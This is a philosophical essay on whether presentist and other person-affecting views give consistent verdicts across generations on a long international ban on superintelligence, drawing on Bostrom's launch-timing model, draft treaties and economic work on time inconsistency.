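# Judging a long ban on superintelligence by the interests of the living: do successive generations' verdicts agree?

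## The ban and the two ways of judging it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task. People who hope for it expect it to bring cures for all diseases and for ageing. Fear that it could kill everyone on Earth has led researchers and campaigners to propose a ban, meaning an enforced worldwide prohibition on building it, whether temporary or permanent.

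How good a ban looks depends on facts that nobody knows well, above all the launch risk, the probability that launching superintelligence at a given date kills everyone. A launch here means building and releasing superintelligence, treated as one irreversible event. The philosopher Nick Bostrom grants in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the real process may be more gradual, but a single date keeps the reasoning simple. The verdict also depends on whose interests count. Presentism, in the moral sense used here and not the unrelated sense from the metaphysics of time, counts only the interests of people alive at the time of the choice. The impersonal view counts the welfare of everyone who might ever live, including people whose existence depends on the choice. A ban that lasts for generations is especially awkward for presentism, because the people alive when governments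 impose it are not the people alive when someone proposes to lift it.

### What a ban would prohibit

The shortest proposal is the single-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released in October 2025. Its signatories want the development of superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or when ordinary AI research becomes the development of superintelligence.

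In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its first article bars parties from developing or deploying superintelligence, and from permitting activities that materially advance toward it. Its practical rules limit computing power. In the version published in 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cap a training run at 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times the cap to train, so the draft would ban a training run of a size that one company has already completed. Clusters of more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000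 in 2025, would have to be kept in monitored facilities.

The draft also restricts research, which it describes as regrettable but necessary. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If this continued for ten years under a fixed limit, a permitted run could achieve what now takes about 59,000 times as much computation (3 to the tenth power). A ban meant to last for decades therefore cannot rely on counting chips alone. But existing AI models would stay in use, and the draft allows for narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. People living under the ban would still get whatever medical progress such tools can bring, which affects how much they lose by waiting.

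Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares urge a similar treaty. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would cause human extinction. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft's training limits match MIRI's, but it has an unusual definition of superintelligence, which covers any AI with enough cognitive superiority to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because this definition depends only on ability, the treaty would also prohibit a superintelligence that wished people well.

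### How long it would last, and what would end it

MIRI's draft treaty has no end date and provides for a review conference every three years. Amendments require consensus on an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China, so either country could keep the ban in force against the other's wishes. A state may withdraw on twelve months' notice, but that would not lift the ban. Under the draft's last article, the state must then give up its large chip clusters, and it remains exposed to sanctions and even military action if it tries to build superintelligence alone.

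The ban would have unlimited duration, but Scher and colleagues at MIRI do not want it to be permanent. They speak of postponing superintelligence for "potentially decades". The conditions they suggest for ending the halt include a field of alignment research (the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) with years of demonstrated success, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls against misuse, and a single, globally monitored project that proceeds carefully. The proposal leaves the exact terms open, and governments might add conditions of their own, for instance on unemployment or the concentration of power.

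Yudkowsky and Soares are harder to place. Bostrom notes that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered people of extraordinary intelligence. If those people must first be born and grow up, the delay would last at least a generation. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for reducing the risk of extinction from AI, begins with measures intended to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In later phases, governments would build a stable system of international oversight, and scientists would work out how to keep transformative AI under human control.

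For a view that counts only the living, a ban's length matters because it affects how many of the people alive at the start will still be alive at the end. In Bostrom's model, one person in 40 dies each year. At that constant rate, about 78% of those alive when a ban begins would survive ten years of it and 61% would survive twenty, but only 8% would survive a hundred. Real mortality rises with age, so the last figure is too high. The shorter plans would therefore concern mostly the same people from beginning to end. A ban that lasts until alignment research matures might not, because nobody can say in advance how long that will take.

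The Future of Life Institute's second condition, "public buy-in", must mean the support of the public at the time the prohibition is lifted. If the prohibition lasts for sixty years, the consent that ends it will come mostly from people who were not born when it began. The scientific condition does not depend on who is alive, at least if the scientists consider only the launch risk.

None of these proposals is in force. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposal does not exist, so MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, outlines a staged approach. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels and jointly test verification methods before agreeing to binding limits on training. Other critics of the race want less than a ban. Axios'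 *First look* (2026) reported in July on an essay by six people, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. They want to spread the development of superintelligence, which they now expect to take a single year, over perhaps a decade.

### Launching now or never

The simplest way to see what presentism implies is to leave out time. Bostrom does this in the first model of his 2026 paper. He takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which means he considers the interests of existing people and leaves possible future generations aside. (Some other views about who counts fall between this one and the impersonal view.) In the model, the world can either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it.

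Without superintelligence, Bostrom supposes, the average person has 40 years left. That is roughly the global life expectancy at birth, 73 years, less the median age of the world's population, a little over 30. With superintelligence, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and someone who faced that rate for ever could expect to live for about 1,400 years. If p is the launch risk, launching raises life expectancy when

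(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

So a launch that would probably kill everyone can still give the living more expected years than a permanent ban. If the launch has a 50% risk of killing everyone, the average person can expect 700 years, compared with 40 under the ban.

The general form of the condition allows for a difference in quality as well as length. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the value of a year of life before and after it. Launching is then better for the living when

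p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If life after a launch is twice as good, the threshold rises from 97.1% to 98.6%, and it can't rise much further. The threshold is this high mostly because of the assumption that superintelligence would bring rejuvenation, and it would fall a lot if superintelligence did less about ageing. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years, for a total of 60. With no improvement in quality of life, the threshold is then 33%.

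It also rests on treating a life of 1,400 years as worth exactly 35 lives of 40 years. Bostrom doubts that people value years this way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Later in the paper he uses a standard formula for diminishing returns, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from health economics. Applying that formula directly to the 40 and the 1,400 years (a calculation that is not in the paper) lowers the threshold to about 93%, so moderate caution of this kind is not enough to justify the ban.

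Presentism endorses the ban, without any appeal to descendants, if the estimated risk of launching is high enough. Yudkowsky and Soares regard extinction as almost certain. If that means a 99% chance, launching gives the living an average of 14 more years, while abstaining gives them 40. Presentism therefore doesn't always favor acceleration, and support for a ban doesn't require the impersonal view. The interesting cases are those in which the danger is great enough for a presentist to vote for a ban.

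Scher and colleagues hold that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and point out that regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere take stringent measures against risks hundreds of times less likely. Bostrom answers this sort of argument by comparing the living, some 170,000 of whom now die every day, to a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may sensibly choose an operation that could kill him, because the disease will kill him anyway. A nuclear regulator who refuses a licence leaves the plant's neighbours as safe as they were before, but refusing to launch superintelligence would still leave the living to face death from old age. The analogy is weaker on consent, since the patient decides for himself, while a launch would impose the risk on everyone, including those who would rather keep the years they have. People's ages also differ, though this matters less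 than one might expect in the now-or-never choice. On Bostrom's figures, someone with 70 years left should accept a risk of up to 95%, and someone with five years left a risk of up to 99.6%.

None of this makes a 97% risk acceptable, and Bostrom does not claim that it does. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations", and he opens the forum version with a warning that it omits other important factors. The model compares launching today only with never launching. A person who prefers launching today to never launching might much prefer to launch in fifteen years, once research has made it safer, so choosing a date needs a fuller model. The calculation also has a moral limitation, because it gives no weight to anyone who does not yet exist. Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for future work.

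### Counting everyone who might live

Bostrom had already considered the matter from the impersonal side in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". The paper concerns how much is lost by delaying technological development, which seems an enormous amount if one counts all the lives that a technologically mature civilisation could support. His one-sentence summary of the paper in 2026 is that very long delays can nevertheless be the best choice in theory if they lower existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects.

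An invented example shows why the delays can be so long. Suppose that a successful launch leads to a future of one billion equally good years, and that a failed launch leaves nothing. Launching now carries a 2% risk of failure, and waiting would reduce it to 1%. Suppose also that the years of waiting are worth nothing, which biases the calculation against delay. Launching now is worth 0.98 × 1,000 million = 980 million expected years, and launching after a delay of d million years is worth 0.99 × (1,000 − d) million. The two are equal when d is about 10.1, so on the impersonal view it would be worth waiting up to about ten million years to reduce the risk by one percentage point. A realistic calculation would also have to include the other dangers that might end humanity in the meantime, but a delay of a century or two would itself use up only a tiny fraction of a future that long.

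The same wait is worthless to the people now alive. On Bostrom's figures, they would give up an expected 1,372 years of life (98% of 1,400) for 40, and the safer launch would come too late for any of them. Deaths are bad on both views, and both may use the same estimate of the launch risk, but they differ over who is there to benefit from the improvement in safety.

Suppose governments impose a ban when the launch risk is 99%. The living, thinking only of themselves, approve, because by the arithmetic above they can expect 40 years with the ban and 14 with a launch. Sixty years of research then bring the risk down to 50%. Most of the people alive by then were born under the ban. If they too have 40 years left and must again choose between launching now and never launching, they can expect 700 years from a launch, so on the presentist view they should lift the ban. On the impersonal view it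 may well be right to keep it, because a billion years are at stake and the risk is still falling.

The example does not show that the new generation has overruled the old one. The founders might have foreseen the fall in risk and agreed from the start that the ban should end when the risk reached 50%. They might also have wanted the ban to end sooner, while more of them were still alive to benefit. So when nothing unforeseen has happened, does a later generation that counts only its own members reject the ban that an earlier generation endorsed by counting only its own? And do successive generations' verdicts move closer to the one that the impersonal view would have given from the start?

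## Who counts, and from what date

Presentism is one of the person-affecting views, on which the moral weight of someone's welfare depends on when, or under what conditions, that person exists. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* sorts these views by which people they treat as extra, meaning that their welfare matters less than everyone else's or not at all. Presentism treats people who do not exist yet as extra. Necessitarianism treats anyone whose existence depends on the choice as extra, so only people who will exist whatever we choose count fully. Actualism treats only people who never exist as extra. An actualist cares about a child who will be born in 2090 as much as about anyone alive today, but not about a child who could be born then but never is.

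Writers often conflate the three views. To Thornley, David Heyd's 1988 view seems presentist in some places and necessitarian in others, and John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter's seems to be all three at different points. Bostrom's contrast between existing people and possible future generations leaves no obvious place for people who do not exist yet but will exist whichever option is chosen. The omission hardly matters for a choice between launching today and never launching, but it matters for a ban with reviews decades apart.

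### One ban, three lists

In an invented history, governments ban superintelligence in 2030, when they could have launched it. They review the ban in 2060 and keep it. At the next review, in 2110, they lift it, and the launch succeeds.

| View | Who counts in 2030 | Who counts in 2060 | Who counts in 2110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Everyone alive in 2030 | Everyone alive in 2060, including those born under the ban | Everyone alive in 2110, few of whom were alive in 2030 |
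| Necessitarianism (launch now or keep waiting) | Everyone alive in 2030 | Everyone alive in 2060 | Everyone alive in 2110 |
| Actualism | Everyone who ever lives in this history, including people born after 2110 | The same people | The same people |

The group of people whose interests count under presentism changes quickly. At Bostrom's constant death rate of one in 40 a year, with births replacing deaths, 53% of the people alive in 2060 would have been born after the ban began. By 2110 the share would be 86%, and higher with realistic mortality.

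Necessitarianism gives the same lists here. A launch might kill everyone, so only the people already alive are sure to exist on both options. A woman born in 2040 does not count in 2030, when her existence depends on what governments decide, but she counts in 2060 because by then she exists whatever the review decides.

The two views disagree when the choice concerns a more distant date. Suppose that in 2030 governments have already settled on a ban and must decide only whether to instruct their successors, in the treaty, to launch in 2060 or in 2110. If that instruction does not affect who has children and when, the woman will be born in 2040 either way. A necessitarian counts her from the start, whereas a presentist in 2030 ignores her. But this condition is hard to meet, because couples who expect rejuvenation in 2060 might put off having children, and a child conceived later would be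 a different child.

Some necessitarians could still count the people born in those years, by using what Thornley calls a wide version of the view. Narrow versions ask whether the very same person exists on both options. Wide versions also pair up different people, so that the child born in 2040 on one plan stands in for the child born in 2041 on the other. Thornley's example is a choice between creating Healthy, whose welfare would be 100, and creating Unhealthy, whose welfare would be 1. Narrow necessitarianism permits either choice, while the wide version requires us to create Healthy. (Presentism has no such variants, since it asks only whether someone exists now.)

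Ignoring everyone whose existence depends on the choice has ugly results. Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, describes a case he calls Bliss or Hell, in which we can give all future people either excellent lives or hellish ones without making ourselves worse off. The two futures contain different people, so anyone who disregards people found in only one of them must find neither future better. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a strong apparatus of control and push the world toward totalitarianism. If the oppression began only after everyone alive in 2030 had died, neither a presentist nor a narrow necessitarian could object to it in 2030 for the sake of its victims. Many philosophers avoid the worst of these results by counting the suffering, but not the happiness, of people whose existence depends on the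 choice. This handles Bliss or Hell, but Arrhenius points out that it fails if the worse future contains lives barely worth living.

### When the choice settles who counts

Actualism looks like the steadiest of the three views because its list of who counts is the same at every date, but that list depends on what governments do. Had they launched superintelligence in 2030, nobody born under the ban in the history above would have been on it. Actualism also fits an ordinary thought, which the philosopher W. V. Quine endorsed, that we should respect the interests of people not yet born, but only of those who will be born.

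Counting people born later can reverse the verdict, as an example with invented figures shows. Eight billion people are alive in 2030, and a launch has a 50% risk of killing everyone. Allowing for that risk, the launch gives the living an average of 700 more years each, or 5,600 billion years in total. If a ban lasts a thousand years instead and the population stays at eight billion, people live 8,000 billion years in total, leaving aside what happens after the ban. Those alive in 2030 get 320 billion of those years, and people born later get the other 7,680 billion.

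If only actual people count, whichever option governments choose turns out to be the better one. If they adopt the ban, everyone who lives under it is actual, and the ban wins by 8,000 billion years to 5,600 billion. If they launch, the people who would have been born under the ban never exist, so their 7,680 billion years are not counted, and the launch wins by at least 5,600 billion to 320 billion.

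Philosophers call it normative variance when what it is permissible to do depends on what one does. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, credits Gustaf Arrhenius and Caspar Hare with observing that actualism leads to it. The standard illustration is about creating a single person. In Spencer's version, from *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, we can create Joy, who would have a happy life, and the choice affects nobody else. If we create her, she is actual, and creating her was better for her and worse for no one, so it was obligatory. If we don't, there is no Joy whose interests could count, so both options were permissible. Spencer accepts these verdicts, which explain why people who decline to have a happy child seem to do nothing wrong.

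Simple actualism has trouble with the case of Misery, a possible person whose life would be wretched. It implies that if we create her, we ought not to have done so, but that if we don't, we were permitted to create her, because no actual person would have been worse off for her creation. Spencer regards this as a plain counterexample. Worse, if we must create one of two equally miserable people, the view implies that whichever one we create, we ought to have created the other. Hare remarks that it is odd to know in advance that whatever one is going to do is what one ought not to do.

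John Broome finds it implausible that a person's duty could depend on what that person does. Krister Bykvist raises a more practical objection. People use a moral theory to decide what to do, but this kind of theory could tell them what was right only once they knew what they were going to do, and by then they would have nothing left to decide. Bykvist still defends the possibility of normative variance, as this dependence is called, and objects chiefly to theories that make wrongdoing unavoidable.

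Two repairs deal with Misery. The first, which Hare calls weak actualism, judges each option by the interests of the people who would exist if we took it. Creating Misery fails this test because she would exist and suffer. Spencer prefers stable actualism, which adds this test to the original one, that an option be best for the people who actually exist. If any options are best by both tests, only those are permissible. Spencer's reason is that a permission is useless if acting on it would remove it.

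Weak and stable actualism, the two repairs to simple actualism, give governments little help in deciding on the thousand-year ban. Each option, the ban or the launch, is best for the people who will exist if governments choose it. Weak actualism therefore permits both. Under stable actualism, as under simple actualism, whichever option governments choose will turn out to have been the only permissible one, so they can't use either theory to decide in advance.

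The example assumes that a good life benefits the person who lives it, compared with never existing. Spencer accepts this, but many defenders of person-affecting views deny it. Without that assumption, the 7,680 billion years do not count in favour of the ban, and the actualist verdict is to launch, whatever governments do. An actualist can therefore avoid the variance in this case, but only by holding that the lives of everyone born under the ban give no reason to adopt it.

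A ban with reviews is also a sequence of choices, and Gustafsson has found a further difficulty with such sequences. If we stop at the first step, Alice exists alone with a well-being of 3. If we go on, Bob will exist too, and we must then choose between giving 2 to Alice and 5 to Bob, and giving 4 to Alice and 1 to Bob. We know that we would choose the larger total, which leaves Alice with 2. Suppose we stop at the first step. Bob never exists, so only Alice counts, and stopping is right because 3 is better for her than 2. Yet she could have had 4 if we had gone on and then favoured her. By following actualism at each step, we miss the outcome that is best for the only person who counts. The founders of a ban could be in Alice's position if they would gain from a ban followed by an early launch but expect the people born under the ban to choose a launch date that suits themselves.

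Presentism avoids normative variance, at least for a single choice. Its verdict on the options does not depend on which one is chosen, because the choice cannot change whose interests count. If governments decide in 2030, those are the interests of the people alive in 2030, whatever the governments decide.

### A curriculum for children not yet born

A presentist gets that stability only by ignoring people who are bound to be born. In *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, the forum writer tlevin (2022) imagines an education official who spends a year designing a better kindergarten curriculum. Six years after the official finishes, once the curriculum has been approved and teachers have been trained, children are happier and learning more. Most of them are five years old, so they did not exist when the official did the work. If only people alive at the time count,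 the work was worth almost nothing. On the same view, a second-grade curriculum would have been worthwhile, because its pupils are a couple of years older.

In another of tlevin's cases, sea walls in Bangladesh take 20 years to build and then save thousands of people from a typhoon. To value the engineers' work, a presentist would have to ask how many of those people were over 20, and so already alive when construction began. In a third case, a hiker leaves broken glass on a path and returns ten years later to see a child cut herself on it. The hiker is relieved to hear that she is eight, because she was not yet born when the hiker left the glass.

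In the comments, Michael Plant called the post uncharitable for ignoring the strongest person-affecting views. tlevin replied that the cases were aimed at what people actually say, and conceded that person-affecting views other than presentism can avoid the problem the cases raise. Actualism avoids it easily, since the pupils will exist. Necessitarianism mostly avoids it too, provided that a report circulating in a government department has little effect on who conceives a child that year.

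A presentist might answer that living people care about the children they expect to have. Bostrom allows that people may have preferences about possible future generations, and future parents would presumably like good schools. This restores some of the curriculum's value, but for the wrong reason. If the parents were indifferent, the children would gain just as much, yet the presentist would have to call the work worthless.

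Scientists who work on safety during a long ban resemble the education official. Suppose their research will make a launch much safer in 2090. In 2030 a presentist values that result only for the sake of people already alive who will survive to 2090, about 22% of the 2030 population at the same constant death rate. In 2090 a presentist will value the same research for the sake of everyone alive then. The curriculum case is more extreme, since hardly any of the pupils were alive at the start, but the discount has the same source. This discount is a serious problem for presentism, whether or not it refutes the view.

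### People who owe their existence to the ban

Someone born under the ban can't easily claim that it harmed her, because without it she would almost certainly not have been born. She might still resent the ban, because she gets ill and grows old in a world that could have had superintelligent medicine since 2030.

The non-identity problem arises because each person comes from one particular egg and sperm, so even a split second's delay in conception would probably have produced somebody else. *The Nonidentity Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites Derek Parfit's question of how many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Parfit's main example is a community that uses up its natural resources. People are slightly better off for two centuries, and then the quality of life falls sharply. But conserving the resources would have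 led to different couples and conceptions. The people who live with the shortage have lives worth living and would not otherwise have existed, so the policy was not worse for any of them.

In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) gives a modern version in which cutting carbon emissions leaves each of the eight billion people now alive slightly worse off and makes life much better for trillions from two centuries on. Those trillions are different people from the ones who would have lived had emissions continued. A ban on superintelligence would change who is born more quickly than a carbon policy would. Without the ban, a failed launch in 2030 would have ended all births, and a successful one would have transformed medicine and probably changed when people had children. In either case, within a few years hardly any of the children born under the ban would have been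 born.

Not everyone accepts that the ban cannot have wronged them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some theorists who accept this kind of conclusion, others who turn to an impersonal view, and others who hold that a choice can harm someone without leaving that person worse off. Pummer reasons from the interests of particular people but treats suffering and happiness differently. On this view, the suffering in a life is a reason not to create it, even if the life is worth living overall, while the happiness in it can make creating the life permissible but never obligatory. The woman born in 2040 could therefore object to the ban's adoption because of the illness and decline in her own life, though her complaint is limited, since she may be very glad to be alive.

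The non-identity problem applies only to decisions made before a person's conception. When governments review the ban in 2060, a woman born in 2040 already exists, whatever they decide. If they keep the ban and she is later dying of old age, she can object that launching superintelligence would have given her better prospects, and nobody can reply that she owes her existence to the 2060 decision. A man born in 2075 can make the same objection only to reviews held after his conception, such as the one in 2110.

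### Looking back and looking ahead

People living in 2060 can ask whether governments were right to adopt the ban in 2030 and whether to keep it. The two answers may differ without contradicting each other.

The woman born in 2040 has a mother who was already an adult when the ban began. Looking back, the mother can compare her life under the ban with the life she would have had without it. On the now-or-never figures, she should be grateful for the ban if the launch risk in 2030 was 99%, but if the risk was 50%, the ban deprived her of centuries of expected life. Her daughter can't make that comparison. The fitting attitude in her case is closer to the one Spencer describes towards Joy, whose creators can be glad they created her but would have had nothing to regret if they hadn't. Looking ahead, however, mother and daughter both stand to gain from a launch once it is safe enough, and the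 daughter's gratitude for the ban gives her no reason to prolong it.

A presentist looking back at the 2030 decision should judge it by the interests of the people alive in 2030. That verdict never changes, however many of those people have since died, so a presentist in 2060 can agree that the founders were right to adopt the ban and still vote to lift it. Judging their decision by the interests of the people alive in 2060 would hold the founders to a standard that presentism did not require them to meet.

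A time inconsistency means ranking the same dated plans differently at a later date although nothing unforeseen has happened. A vote to lift the ban in 2060 does not by itself show one. To find one, we have to compare two forward-looking verdicts on the same pair of plans, such as a launch in 2060 and a launch in 2110. The founders ranked those plans in 2030 for the sake of the people alive then. By 2060, more than half of the people whose interests decide the ranking were born after 2030.

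## When a changed verdict is a time inconsistency

Economists usually illustrate time inconsistency with one person who breaks a plan. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined someone who decides how to spread his consumption over the coming years and stays free to reconsider. Strotz concluded that such a person will generally not keep to the plan, even if his means and desires turn out exactly as he expected.

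In an invented example, a man in 1956 can choose between ten days' holiday in 1957 and fifteen days in 1958. A day of holiday is worth 1 to him if he can have it this year, 0.5 if it is a year away and 0.4 if it is two years away. In 1956 the shorter holiday is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the longer one 15 × 0.4 = 6, so he plans to wait. In 1957 the shorter holiday is worth 10 and the longer one 15 × 0.5 = 7.5, so he takes the ten days. He has learned nothing in the meantime, and he could have predicted in 1956 that he would change his mind.

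In Strotz's model, the value of a plan judged at date τ is the sum, over all dates t, of

λ(t − τ) × u(t),

where u(t) measures how good things are at t, and the weight λ depends only on how far away t is. As τ moves forward, the weights move with it. The man will keep to his plan if the relative weight of any two dates stays the same as they draw nearer. This requires λ(t − τ) = k^(t − τ) for some constant k, which amounts to discounting at a constant rate. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, for instance, he would plan in 1956 to take the ten days and would then take them. Caring about a particular calendar date does no harm. If Strotz looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, the date matters just as much to him in March as in August.

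A person who expects that he will later want to change his plan can commit himself in advance, or he can choose the best plan that he will actually carry out. Strotz committed himself by taking his salary over twelve months rather than nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used.

### Consistency, stationarity and invariance

People can give different answers at different dates without breaking any plan. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) distinguishes three properties that much of the earlier literature had conflated, and tests them on first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. In week 0, the students chose between $100 immediately and various sums a week later, and between $100 in week 4 and various sums in week 5. They made the second choice again in week 4, when the $100 was available immediately. Halevy used their choices to work out how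 large the later payment had to be before each student would wait.

Suppose a student in week 0 asks for $104 in week 1 in place of $100 now. Her preferences are stationary if only the gap between the payments matters to her, so in week 0 she also asks for $104 in week 5 in place of $100 in week 4. They are time invariant if she applies the same rule at every date, so in week 4 she again asks for $104 a week later in place of $100 immediately. They are time consistent if in week 4 she ranks the payments of weeks 4 and 5 as she did in week 0.

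Any two of these properties imply the third. In week 0, she names $104 for putting off an immediate payment by a week. If she is stationary, she also names $104 in week 0 for the wait from week 4 to week 5. If she is time invariant, she names $104 for that wait when Halevy asks her in week 4. If she is both, her two answers about that wait are the same, so she is consistent. If she is consistent, those two answers must be the same, so being stationary makes her time invariant and vice versa.

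Of the 117 students in the main experiment, 41 had all three properties. Another 15 were consistent without being stationary, and 25 were stationary in week 0 but gave a different answer in week 4. Whether someone's choices are stationary is therefore only weak evidence of whether she will keep to a plan. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in consistency and none in stationarity.

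For a ban, asking people in 2030 and again in 2060 whether to launch now or wait thirty years therefore tests time invariance, not time consistency.

### Four reasons for ending a ban

Suppose governments endorse a ban in 2030 and people in 2110 reject it. We can compare the possible reasons using a simple invented population. Eight billion people are alive at any time, spread evenly over all ages, and everyone dies at exactly 80 unless superintelligence is launched first. A successful launch gives everyone then alive 1,400 more years, based on Bostrom's figures.

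One possibility is that research has turned up something unforeseen. The founders could not have predicted the discovery, but they could have adopted a policy for responding to discoveries. Bostrom models such a policy. A new AI system has one of seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, so the average is 50%. Researchers test it repeatedly as they make it safer, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Ignoring the progress between tests, one pass lowers the estimated risk from 50% to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80% (this calculation is not in the paper). Under the rule "launch if the estimate is below 30%", people would launch after a pass and hold back after a failure, as the founders wanted in both cases. Even if no rule anticipated the discovery, people in 2110 can ask how the founders would have ranked the plans had they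 known about it. If the founders would have agreed with them, the new evidence explains the whole change.

The launch risk may also have fallen just as everyone expected. Suppose the founders foresee a risk of 99% in 2030, 50% in 2060 and 45% in 2090. Asked in 2030 whether to launch now or wait thirty years, a presentist says to wait. Asked again in 2060, a presentist says to launch, because all eight billion people then alive can expect 700 years each, whereas only five billion of them would live until 2090, and they could then expect just 770. But the presentist in 2030 already preferred a launch in 2060 to one in 2090, since five billion of the people alive in 2030 would reach the earlier date and only two billion the later. So the answer to "now or in thirty years?" changes even though the ranking of 2060 and 2090 stays the same. Halevy describes students in a similar position. A student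 may distrust the experimenter at first and insist on immediate payment, yet say she expects to be more patient in week 4 if the money is still on offer, in which case waiting then is consistent with what she said.

Attitudes may have changed instead. Bostrom discusses, and rejects, the view that a life is full at about seventy and that further years add little to it. Founders who held this view would insist on a low launch risk, because a failed launch could deprive the young of their seventy years, while much of what a successful one offered would be years the founders thought hardly worth having. If people in 2110 want centuries of extra life, they will accept a higher risk. This change of values would alter the verdict of any moral view, even an impersonal one, that lets people's own preferences settle how good their lives are. Even if the founders foresaw the change, presentism would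 not have produced the conflict.

The remaining possibility is that evidence, expectations and attitudes stay the same and only the people counted change. In the invented population, nobody alive in 2030 is still alive after 2110, so a presentist in 2030 is indifferent between a launch in 2110 and a permanent ban. In 2110, with a launch risk of 5%, launching gives eight billion people 1,330 expected years each, compared with 40 under the ban, so the presentist wants to launch. Halevy defines consistency in terms of indifference, so this change from indifference to preference already violates it.

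A verdict can fully reverse at an earlier review. Suppose everyone correctly expects a launch risk of 70% in 2060 and 5% in 2110. The table gives the expected years of life after 2060, in billions, for people alive in 2060.

| Plan | Five billion people born before the ban | Three billion people born under the ban | Everyone alive in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in 2060 | 2,100 | 1,260 | 3,360 |
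| Launch in 2110 | 125 | 4,140 | 4,265 |

In 2030 a presentist uses the first column and prefers the launch in 2060, by 2,100 to 125. In 2060 the presentist uses the last column and prefers to wait until 2110, by 4,265 to 3,360. The ranking has reversed even though every forecast came true, so this is a time inconsistency. Presentism causes it by counting only the people alive at the time of the judgment, a group that changes between 2030 and 2060. An impersonal view that gives all dates equal weight counts the same people throughout, so its ranking could not reverse in this way.

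A change in who counts can reverse a verdict, but it need not. In this example, the population of 2060 has the same ages and prospects as that of 2030. Presentism is therefore time invariant here, and the founders too would have chosen to wait if their choice had been between launching at once with a 70% risk and launching in fifty years with a 5% risk. By Halevy's result, the reversal must come from a failure of stationarity. The founders rank the two launches differently when both are moved thirty years later, because the safer one then falls beyond their lifetimes. As long as each generation has the same ages and prospects as the last, a presentist's successive verdicts agree exactly when they are stationary.

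### Whose inconsistency is it?

Nobody in the table changes their mind. The five billion people born before the ban wanted a launch in 2060 and still want it when that year comes. The three billion born since want to wait, but they had no earlier opinion to change. If everyone voted on self-interest, the launch would win by five to three. Waiting wins only when a presentist adds up the years, because the young have much more to gain from it. Bostrom notes the same conflict among people alive today, in that the old should generally want an earlier launch than the young.

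Strotz thought that even the ordinary case of one person was partly a conflict of this kind. He described an individual over time as "an infinity of individuals" and compared him to a family of brothers with an estate. The oldest brother divides each year's income according to how much he cares about each of them, himself included. Every year the oldest dies, as they all knew he would, and the next takes over. The current head might set up a trust that his successors cannot revoke, or favour the brothers he likes best while he still can. Strotz meant the brothers as an analogy for one person, but a long ban does pass from one set of people to another.

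Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, consider groups whose members are each consistent but discount the future at different rates. If a group ranks plans by a weighted sum of its members' welfare, and more than one rate carries weight, its ranking can be time consistent or time invariant but not both. To remain consistent, the group must multiply each member's weight every year by that member's discount factor and then rescale the weights to add up to one. If two members with factors of 0.99 and 0.95 start with equal weights, the more patient one must have about 89% of the total after fifty years. Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, derives the same shift in weights for a group that shares its savings and consumption efficiently. A group that instead returns to equal weights at every meeting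 has a time-invariant ranking, but it may overturn its own plans even though no member ever does.

A presentist does something similar at each review of a ban, listing the living anew and giving each person full weight. To guarantee consistency, the presentist would have to keep using the 2030 list, which would leave out everyone born under the ban, and by 2110 nobody on it would still be alive. Millner and Heal argue that time invariance is often a bad principle for decisions within one group, but find it more plausible as a description of decisions that pass from one group to another, as between generations.

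Suppose the people of 2030 and those of 2060 are simply two groups with different interests. The change of verdict then resembles a change of government. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (Dong-Xuan and Bich, 2024) lists changes of government among the known sources of inconsistent policy, along with a single planner who combines conflicting preferences. Neither group has reasoned badly, and no argument about consistency could persuade either to give way. They need a fair way to settle whose interests prevail. Unlike Strotz, who bound himself when he spread out his salary, founders who write the 2060 launch into a treaty that their successors cannot change are mostly binding other people.

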